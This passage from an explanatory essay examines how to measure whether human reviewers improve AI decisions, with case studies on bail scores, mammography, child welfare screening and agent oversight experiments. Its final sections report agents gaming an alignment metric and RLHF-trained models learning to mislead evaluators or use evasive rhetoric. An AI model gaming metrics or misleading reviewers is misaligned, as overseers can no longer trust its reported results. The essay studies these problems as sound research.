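| Best score at the reviewer's rate | 90 | 87.3 |
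| Actual score | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 2.7 |
| Discrimination loss | 10 | 7.3 |

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 5 points that combining the two could add, so they can compare experiments with different scoring.

The cautious reviewer has a reliance loss of zero but would still do better by following the AI more often. Of the 24 AI answers this reviewer accepted, 71% were correct, which is also the AI's success rate across all 35 disagreements, so the reviewer chose no better than chance. A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad does best to follow the stronger source every time, which here would raise the score from 80 to 85. The ideal rate of reliance is right only for a reviewer who can also tell when to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that changing one loss will probably affect the other.

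They applied the method to three published experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their answers. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people improving on the AI, however well they used its advice. It could still show differences between displays, and participants who saw the AI's accuracy were better at telling when to follow it than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction.

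Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from the US law school admission test. The pairs beat both the person and the AI alone, so the experiment was a success by the strictest comparator, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Most of the shortfall came from participants following the AI on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, and participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall. Participants therefore needed help recognizing the questions the AI was likely to get wrong, and telling them to trust it less would have done little good.

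The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, both as a probability and as a yes-or-no answer. Participants with the AI did better than people alone when scored on their probabilities, but about the same when scored on their yes-or-no answers. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference between participants who saw the AI's prediction immediately and those who first made their own. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

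The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. Without repeated cases, the calculation can count a chance pattern as one that an ideal decision-maker would have spotted, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions after grouping similar cases, which makes this less of a concern. The method also assumes that people choose between two answers, so it doesn't suit a planner who can enter any number. Someone also has to decide what each outcome is worth. If every correct decision earns one point, all errors count as equally bad, as they do in ordinary accuracy.

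### What short laboratory tasks leave out

Average accuracy can hide the rare failures that a reviewer is mainly there to catch. A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they worry about such failures, and that errors in 1% or even 0.1% of cases can cripple a software system. In a session of 30 trials, a participant has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs in 1% of cases, and about a 3% chance if it occurs in 0.1%. Few participants would see such an error, let alone learn to recognize it.

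Even an experiment large enough to include these errors could mislead if it measured only overall accuracy. A person can catch harmful errors and still lower the share of correct decisions, as the reviewer does in the invented table of 1,000 cases. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and overall accuracy ignores severity.

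Vaccaro and colleagues agree that people may be worth including if they prevent rare, very harmful errors, and they recommend measures that include the expected cost of each kind of error. They also consider it appropriate to compare the human-AI pair with the person alone in high-stakes settings. That comparison is reasonable if a person has to make the decision anyway, but it can't show whether a reviewer catches the AI's rare failures, because the pair can outperform the person just by copying a better AI.

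Stakes also differ between experiments and professional work. Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, account for 164 of the 370 effects in the 2024 meta-analysis. A doctor who could be sued might check the AI's advice more carefully than a crowdworker would, or might follow it more readily to avoid having to justify departing from it. In the newer meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so laboratory averages may understate how much AI helps professionals, but this result doesn't show how much professionals improve on the AI.

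Laboratory tasks also tend to give people little information that the AI lacks. In the hotel and law-school experiments, the person and the AI worked from the same review or question, but the merchants in the retail experiments could ask suppliers how a new part was selling. Such knowledge raises the rational benchmark, because an ideal decision-maker would follow the person instead of the AI in more cases.

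*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that a higher benchmark score shows that an AI's output is more useful on its own, but the value of assistance depends on how useful the output and the person's own information are together. If a new version of an AI improves only on cases that people already get right, its score rises, but an ideal decision-maker who combines its output with the person's information may gain nothing.

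Later work tries to measure this extra information directly. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) estimates how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from recorded information that people fail to use, and how much useful information is in people's decisions but not in the records. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) makes the same estimates for the decisions of people and AI. A reviewer who scores lower than the AI can still know something it does not. An organization might then gain more by using that knowledge in the AI's forecast or decision than by giving the reviewer a veto or removing them.

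## Courts, clinics and child welfare: how the cost of each error changes the verdict

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 cases, 50 of them harmful. On its own, it misses 20 of the harmful cases and raises 40 false alarms. With a reviewer who can overrule it, misses fall to 10 and false alarms rise to 90.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 40 | 94% | 60% |
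| AI with reviewer | 10 | 90 | 90% | 80% |

The reviewer lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and raises the share of harmful cases caught by 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The reviewer prevents 10 misses at the price of 50 extra false alarms, or five for each miss. The two arrangements are therefore equally good if one miss is as bad as five false alarms. We can call this number the break-even cost ratio:

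false alarms added / misses prevented = (90 − 40) / (20 − 10) = 5.

Keeping the reviewer makes sense only for people who consider a miss more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

Common metrics have a cost ratio built in, even if nobody chose it. Accuracy counts every error once, so its ratio is 1. The average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate has a ratio of 19, as in the earlier example with the same base rate. The break-even ratio of 5 is between the two, so accuracy is worse with the reviewer, while the average error rate improves from 22.1% to 14.7%.

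The break-even ratio also depends on the base rate. Suppose the reviewer's effects on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but only 10 of the 1,000 cases are harmful. The reviewer then prevents 2 misses and adds about 52 false alarms, or about 26 false alarms for each miss prevented. If 200 cases are harmful, the reviewer prevents 40 misses and adds about 42 false alarms, or about 1 for each miss prevented. A reviewer who looks worthwhile in a test with many harmful cases may therefore not be worthwhile in practice, where they are rare.

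The reviewer's time also counts. If checking one case counts a hundredth as much as a false alarm, checking all 1,000 counts as much as 10 false alarms, and the break-even ratio rises from 5 to 6.

### A risk score for judges

Courts usually don't know the outcome of every decision, as we do in the worked case, so it is harder to find out whether a judge improves on a risk score or the reverse. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

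*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares a judge alone, a judge with a risk score, and the score alone. It uses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to set cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The score comes from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will fail to appear in court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the assessment in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

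In bail decisions, a miss means giving a signature bond to someone who then fails to appear or commits a crime, and a false alarm means requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither.

Without the assessment, the judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases, while the formula recommended it in 36.5%. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 75%, but barely changed how often the judge set cash bail, which rose to 25.6% of cases.

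The researchers could not count false alarms directly, because nobody can observe what a person who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment still let them compare the number of false alarms when the judge had the score and when the judge did not. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people in each group would appear in court if released on a signature bond, and that the judge gives such a bond to 60 of those 80 in one group and 62 in the other. The first group then has 20 false alarms and the second has 18. The researchers can observe the 60 and the 62 but not the 80, and the difference in false alarms is 2 whatever that total is.

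Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in misses, false alarms or total errors when the judge saw the score. Since neither kind of error clearly changed, weighting one more heavily is unlikely to produce a clear verdict. The researchers also looked for a rule that would show the score only where it helped. For new crimes, the best rule they found would show the score only when the risk ratings were high, and would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

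### When the judge is better than the score

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, but the researchers knew what the formula recommended in every case. In the group where the judge did not see the score, the judge chose a signature bond in 195 cases where the formula recommended cash bail, and the researchers could observe what happened. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail where the formula recommended a signature bond, so the outcome under that bond is unknown. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that the score alone could have had.

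About 5% of the people in the trial were involved in a new violent crime. If the same was true of the 195, the score alone would have flagged about 10 cases that the judge missed and added about 185 false alarms. At best for the score, none of the 89 people in the other group would have committed a violent crime, so it would have avoided 89 of the judge's false alarms but still had about 96 more overall. Even then, the score alone would be the better choice only if one violent crime was at least as bad as about 10 false alarms. At worst, all 89 would have committed a violent crime, and the score alone would have had far more misses than the judge as well as more false alarms.

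Ben-Michael and colleagues allowed for sampling error in this calculation and varied the weight of a false alarm from a hundredth to a hundred times that of a miss. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better than the score alone if a false alarm was at least 0.35 times as bad as a miss, meaning that a miss was no worse than about 2.9 false alarms. For failure to appear, the judge was clearly better only if a missed court date was no worse than about 0.6 false alarms. When misses mattered more than this, it was unclear from the data which was better. The score alone was not clearly better at any of the weights they tried.

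Many people would consider a violent crime worse than three unnecessary demands for bail. For them, the trial does not establish that the judge should keep the decision, but it also gives no evidence for handing it to the score. The judge's advantage comes from avoiding false alarms, so it matters most to people who think unnecessary cash bail does serious harm.

The definition of an error is also debatable, because cash bail counts as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if they pay the bail and offend anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that judging a decision by what it prevents would require stronger assumptions. Their interim data cover around 40% of the cases in the trial, and they present the results mainly as an illustration of the method.

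They gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Much stronger models now exist, so this result is a poor guide to what current AI would do.

### A mammography trial with fewer misses and no more false alarms

Sometimes the relative weight given to the two kinds of error doesn't matter, because one arrangement does at least as well on both. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening appears to be such a case. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported it in *The Lancet*, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. About 106,000 women received either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, or screening with AI support. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography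 Screening*, the AI sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

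The first two rows come from Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and the third from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Gommers and colleagues define interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled one.

Higher sensitivity at the same specificity is an improvement however harmful a miss is, but the size of the improvement depends on how we measure it. Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points, a clear gain, while the 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning that its interval cancer rate was not worse by more than a preset margin, and it passed this test.

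The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. If all the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, the AI-supported group should have had over 70 fewer interval cancers, but it had only about 11 fewer.

Chance differences between the groups may explain part of this gap. The rest of the extra cancers would have appeared later, or might never have caused symptoms. Finding a dangerous cancer two years early can save a life, but finding a harmless one leads to unnecessary treatment. Both finds raise sensitivity, and the harmless one does not lower specificity, because the woman does have cancer. If the AI-supported group had had the same total number of cancers as the other group and still had 82 interval cancers, its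 sensitivity would have been about 77% instead of 80.5%.

Some evidence suggests that the AI helped with cancers that matter. The abstract, reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026), reports fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics. Earlier results from the trial also showed that the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. With a reduction that large, a hospital could reasonably adopt the system even if it only matched two radiologists at finding cancer.

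The trial is strong evidence for adding AI to a team of radiologists, but it doesn't test whether human oversight improves on AI alone, because radiologists read mammograms in both groups.

### How child welfare workers overrode a risk score

In child welfare, people disagree about both which outcomes count as errors and how serious each error is. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. In the first version, the score combined predictions of two events within two years: a new report about a child whose case the county had not investigated, and the removal from home of a child whose case it had investigated. The highest removal scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a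 supervisor could cancel.

Because of a technical fault, the tool received some incorrect data for more than a year and sometimes displayed a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones to see how workers responded to the errors. Workers and supervisors went ahead with 66% of all the investigations that the tool marked as mandatory, but with only 57% of those it marked by mistake.

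The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% in the second. The investigators who decide whether to provide services don't see the score, so their decisions are fairly independent evidence that the workers chose well.

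Workers did not show the same skill when scores were too high, except in the top range. They were therefore better at preventing misses than false alarms, so the value of their overrides depends partly on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

The fault may have been unusually easy for people to catch. Workers could still see the correct information in the county's records and had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who started after the tool's introduction would do as well. Their results are good evidence that people can protect a system against faulty data, but weaker evidence about whether people can correct a model that is working as intended.

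### Accuracy and racial disparity

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. It measures accuracy and the racial gap, the difference between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigates. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison after the county sent corrected data and advised excluding different cases.

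| | Score alone | Workers with score |
|---|---|---|
| Original data: accuracy | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Original data: racial gap | 20 points | 9 points |
| Corrected data: accuracy | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Corrected data: racial gap | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |

In the original data, whether the workers helped depended on the metric. They lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and reduced the racial gap by 11 points. By the same break-even reasoning, their overrides were worthwhile if reducing the gap by one point was worth losing at least 0.4 points of accuracy.

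With the corrected data, this conflict disappeared, because the workers did better on both measures. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show whether the workers or the tool are more accurate. That seems right, since all four accuracy figures are close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The result for the racial gap is much more robust. In the original study, Cheng and colleagues tried other cut-off scores from 10 upwards, and the workers had the smaller gap at every one.

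The workers reduced the gap while overruling the tool in both directions for both Black and white children. In the original data, they declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children against the score's recommendation. They also investigated 13.1% of Black children whom the score alone would have left out, and the published totals imply a figure of about 19.5% for white children. Several workers told the researchers that they did not consider race, while others said they tried to allow for bias in who gets reported. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families in the county.

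A smaller racial gap in investigations isn't necessarily fairer. If workers investigate 10 fewer Black children in every 100, the gap falls by 10 points whether those children were safe or in danger. Judging fairness requires comparing children who face similar risks, and the result depends on how risk is measured. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that before the tool's introduction, the county was 11 points more likely to investigate reports about Black children. The gap was 6 points among reports with the same risk score, and an estimated 8.8 to 10.5 points among children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The risk score draws on past contact with public agencies, so comparing children with equal scores may hide some of the unfairness that the tool's critics object to.

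### Which outcome should count

In the accuracy figures above, an investigation counts as correct if the county removed the child from home within two years or received another report within two months. A decision not to investigate counts as correct if neither happened. Workers told Cheng and colleagues that these events were poor signs of abuse or neglect. A new report may concern something unrelated, or come from a divorced parent retaliating against the other. A child may enter foster care because of a conflict with a parent, with no suspicion of abuse. The workers also said they were looking for immediate dangers, such as a home with no food, rather than trying to predict what would happen over two years.

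The county's decisions also affect the outcomes that researchers use to judge those decisions. Only the child welfare system can remove a child, and it is more likely to do so after an investigation. If the score recommends an investigation but a worker decides against it and the child stays at home, researchers who use removal as the outcome will count the worker as right and the score as wrong, even if an investigator would have found grounds for removal. Using new reports as the outcome can distort the comparison in the other direction, because they are probably more likely when the county hasn't investigated.

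The tool's developers saw problems with using new reports as an outcome and dropped that outcome from the model in 2018. In *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organization, questions the developers' definition of accuracy. It also says that, even by that definition, a different design could have been less discriminatory without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

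Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, object to Cheng and colleagues' comparison with the score used without people. They call this use "purely theoretical" because the county never intended it. Instead, they compared about 80,000 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The racial gap in investigations narrowed by 3.3 points, and both false alarms and misses became less common for Black and white children. But they defined these errors by whether the county later removed a child from home, which is one of the outcomes the workers dispute.

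The two studies can both be right, because the tool may have helped workers reduce the gap even though using it without them would have widened it. The evidence that it helped workers reduce the gap is weaker, however. The gap fell from 11.3 to 9 points in the original data that Cheng and colleagues used, but only from 7.8 to 7.1 in the corrected data. Other changes in the county could also have affected a comparison over time.

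Measuring an outcome that the agency does not control would avoid some of these problems. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child protection system, Grimon and Mills gave workers access to a risk score for randomly chosen cases. Access reduced how many children went to hospital with injuries, as Rittenhouse and colleagues report, and narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. Injuries that bring children to hospital are much closer to the harm that child protection is meant to prevent than new reports or removals are, although they do not capture every form of neglect. The finding on race is less certain to apply in Allegheny County, where over half of reports involve a Black child, because only 4% of the children in contact with the agency in the experiment were Black.

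## Safety evaluations in which a person reviews an AI's output

A judge or a child welfare worker makes the decision and can consult a score. In many AI safety plans, by contrast, a person checks work done by an agent, which is an AI that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Researchers who test this arrangement also have to choose an error metric, a comparator and a set of cases.

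Few studies show directly how much these choices matter. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI consists of either conceptual arguments or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Two small experiments from 2026 measured the same reviews in several ways, and the measures gave conflicting results. But neither experiment compared an AI with and without a reviewer at a realistic failure rate, which would be the closest equivalent to the company records. For rare failures, the argument rests mainly on arithmetic and on analogy with forecasting, courts and clinics.

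### Two experiments with people who check agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display meant to make a web-browsing agent's mistakes easier to find. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They saw four answers with the standard display, a long record of the agent's steps, and four with the new display, which also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

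| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows are calculated from the published percentages and averages. Accuracy rose by four percentage points, but only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers. They accepted 11 wrong answers with each display, so an evaluator who cared only about missed failures would see no benefit. Participants also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider the gain in accuracy meaningful, and with 12 participants it could easily be due to chance.

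Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six Python programming tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. They could only submit code that passed the checks, so the pass rate could not distinguish these 28 successes from the 43 failures. Confidence ratings were little better at distinguishing them, since participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

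Participants saw the results of their first three solutions between the two rounds of the experiment. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, while their average confidence fell from 4.17 to 4.09. A company that judged its reviewers by their stated confidence would have missed the improvement.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But people who gave themselves higher ratings overall were not necessarily more thorough, so a company could not use the ratings to compare reviewers.

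Rates of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish successes from failures either. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who did not fix one. They also took almost twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although part of that time presumably went on the repair.

The study's own measure of effective oversight records whether a participant found and fixed a planted defect, so it counts misses but not false alarms. Needlessly rewriting correct code would not lower a reviewer's score.

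### When harmful cases are rare

Experimenters plant failures because reviewers would otherwise have little to find. Failures are usually much rarer in real use, which raises the break-even cost ratio.

In the 1,000-case example from the courts section, 50 cases were harmful and the break-even cost ratio was 5. The AI alone missed 40% of harmful cases and flagged 4.2% of harmless ones. With the reviewer, those rates were 20% and 9.5%. Now suppose that only 1 case in 1,000 is harmful. A million cases would then produce these results:

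| | AI alone | AI with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 400 | 200 |
| False alarms | 42,063 | 94,642 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 90.5% |
| Average of miss rate and false-alarm rate | 22.1% | 14.7% |
| Share of flagged cases that are harmful | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The reviewer prevents 200 misses and adds 52,579 false alarms, so the break-even cost ratio is about 263. For any base rate p, it is

0.263 × (1 − p)/p,

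where 0.263 is the rise in the false-alarm rate divided by the fall in the miss rate.

The average of the two error rates doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are, so it is the same as before and still favours the reviewer. It now counts one missed harmful case as much as 999 false alarms, up from 19. Accuracy still counts the two kinds of error equally and still favours the AI alone, but an AI that flagged nothing would be more accurate than either, at 99.9%.

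Safety evaluations may be even more sensitive to the choice of metric than forecasting studies, where switching from MAE to MAPE makes the weight of each error depend on demand. If the share of harmful cases falls from 5% in a test to 0.1% in real use, the number of false alarms that the reviewer adds for each miss prevented grows more than fiftyfold.

Whether 263 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm the failure would cause. Few people would accept that many to prevent one rude answer, but many would accept thousands to stop an agent from deleting a hospital's records. A metric that counts every failure equally cannot reflect this difference.

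Suppose a minor failure is as bad as 100 false alarms and a severe one as bad as 10,000. If all 200 misses that the reviewer prevents are minor, the benefit is equivalent to avoiding 20,000 false alarms, well below the 52,579 that the reviewer adds. If four of them are severe, the benefit rises to 59,600 and outweighs the added false alarms. Those four are only 0.4% of the harmful cases, so if the reviewer missed them too, the miss rate would rise only from 20% to 20.4%.

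A test with a natural mix of cases could hardly detect a reviewer's effect on the share of harmful cases caught. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. To show reliably that a reviewer raises the share caught from 60% to 80%, each arrangement needs about 80 harmful cases, or roughly 80,000 sampled cases. Testing for severe failures would require far more.

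Planting failures gives a test enough wrong answers to measure how often reviewers catch them, but the resulting overall accuracy applies only to that test. With the standard display, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 24 correct ones. Accepting every answer would have given 50% accuracy, and their review raised it to 73%. If the agent were wrong in only 5% of tasks and reviewers kept the same error rates, they would stop about 27 wrong answers in every 1,000 tasks and reject about 79 correct ones. Accuracy would then fall from 95% to about 90%. This is an illustration rather than a prediction, because the rate of rejecting correct answers is based on only two rejections.

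*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tests software that lets an agent's safe actions proceed and sends doubtful ones to a person. Of the 125 actions in the test set, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, only 42 are labelled safe. The expected cost depends on this base rate because it is averaged over all actions, while the share of dangerous actions allowed and the share of safe actions sent to a person do not. A setting that minimizes the expected cost on this set would probably send too many actions to a person in an office where nearly everything the agent does is safe.

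Sending more actions to a person for review could itself increase the risk. In the paper's simulation, reviewers become more likely to miss a dangerous action as their workload grows. A more cautious setting therefore reduces the number of dangerous actions that the software lets through but can increase the number that the person approves. An evaluation of the software alone would count only the reduction. The reviewers are simulated, so the results cannot show how quickly real people tire.

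People may also check less carefully when failures are rare. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, and participants overall did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Still, if attention fades this quickly, a test full of failures will understate the share of failures a reviewer misses at work.

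The reviewer's time matters more as errors become rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) studied this with AI reviewers that checked drafts containing figures from companies' financial statements. Each lookup took 3 minutes, and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Nine lookups, or 27 minutes, were enough to catch every planted error, so a full check saved time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts were defective.

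That threshold compares a full check with no check. A single lookup caught 32% of the defective drafts, so under the same time assumptions it saves more time than it takes once 1.6% of drafts are defective. A full check is worthwhile over a single lookup only when more than 5.9% of drafts are defective. If 1 draft in 1,000 were defective, an escaped error would have to waste 450 hours to justify a full check over none.

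### Better judgment or a greater readiness to flag

A reviewer can catch more harmful cases by distinguishing them better from harmless ones or simply by flagging more cases. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that harmful cases look more suspicious to the reviewer on average than harmless ones, although the two groups overlap. The threshold is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer flags a case. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the difference between the two groups' average levels of suspicion, measured in standard deviations.

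If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of harmful cases flagged and F is the share of harmless cases flagged. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

| | H | F | d-prime | Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
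| AI alone | 60% | 4.2% | 0.25 + 1.73 = 1.98 | 1.73 |
| AI with reviewer | 80% | 9.5% | 0.84 + 1.31 = 2.15 | 1.31 |

Most of the change in the 1,000-case example therefore comes from flagging cases more readily. At the lower threshold, the AI alone would have raised the same 90 false alarms and caught about 37 of the 50 harmful cases instead of 30. With the reviewer, the total was 40, so about seven of the ten additional catches came from the lower threshold and about three from better judgment. Even those three are uncertain, because with only 50 harmful cases each d-prime has a standard error of about 0.2, which is larger than the difference between the two d-primes.

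An organization that wants more caution can often get it by adjusting the AI's threshold, without paying a reviewer. It is then better to compare the reviewed system with the AI alone at the same false-alarm rate than with the AI at its original threshold. This requires an AI that gives each case a score, because one that gives only a yes or no may have no threshold to adjust.

Langer and colleagues argue that human oversight is effective only if the reviewer detects errors reliably and intervenes effectively. They describe detection in terms of sensitivity and response bias, which is a tendency to flag too readily or too rarely. A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better information or training, while one with a response bias may only need to know how serious each kind of error is.

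D-prime does not measure intervention. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it, and a reviewer who notices that something is wrong may still fail to repair it correctly.

It also cannot show where the threshold should be, which depends on the base rate and the costs. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag a case when its appearance is more than

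(1 − p)/(p × k)

times as likely in a harmful case as in a harmless one. With a base rate of 5% and a cost ratio of 19, this number is 1, and the best threshold for the AI alone is 0.99 standard deviations above the average harmless case. With a base rate of 0.1% and the same cost ratio, the number is about 53 and the best threshold is 2.99. The AI would then catch only 16% of harmful cases. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must consider a miss far worse than 19 false alarms, or look for an overseer with a much higher d-prime.

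### The share of a gap that oversight closes

Some researchers study how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and trained a larger model on its imperfect labels. They introduced a metric called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor).

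The student is the larger model after this training, and the ceiling is that model's score when it learns from correct labels. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* explains that 0 means the student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it reaches its full capability.

Like percentage errors when demand is low, PGR becomes unstable when its denominator is small:

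| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Share of the supervisor's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 88% | 89% | 90% | 0.5 | 8.3% |

PGR is 0.5 in both cases, although the student gains 15 percentage points over the supervisor in one and 1 point in the other. On a test of 1,000 questions, the student's score of 89% in the 1-point case has a standard error of about 1 point, enough to move PGR to 0 or 1. The score of 75% in the 15-point case has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which would move PGR only to about 0.45 or 0.55. These figures treat the supervisor's score and the ceiling as exact, but in practice both are uncertain. If the gap between them is small, the measured ceiling may fall below the supervisor's score.

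Averaging performance gap recovered (PGR) across tasks can reverse the conclusion about whether a method helps. Suppose a method raises the score on one task from 60% to 75% and lowers it on another from 88% to 86%, with a ceiling of 90% on both. The average score rises from 74% to 80.5%. But PGR is 0.5 on the first task and −1 on the second, so the average PGR is −0.25 and the method seems to do harm. If we instead add up the score changes and divide by the sum of the initial gaps to the ceiling, PGR is 13/32, or about 0.41, and the method seems to help.

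Researchers still use performance gap recovered (PGR). In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five further days. Both results used the same pair of models, so a difference in the gap probably doesn't explain the agents' lead. But according to The Decoder's headline, the gains vanished in production. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the metric in unexpected ways. It considers the key bottleneck to be finding metrics that agents can improve without overfitting to quirks of the test, a problem that a stable ratio would not have solved.

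### Approval and correctness

When nobody knows the right answer, evaluators often use people's approval as a proxy for correctness. Developers also train models on approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly or that another model predicts they would rate highly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues compared human approval of models' output with its correctness. They gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing these reviewers but no better at the tasks, so the training was a success only when measured by approval.

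Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They explain that the reward in the programming experiment came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so the model was not learning from human approval. But they accept the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

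*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model before and after RLHF, supports that point. After RLHF, the share of responses given the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On political questions, the model also used more weasel words (up 9.8%) and more empty rhetoric (up 6.1%), so satisfaction rose while candour fell.

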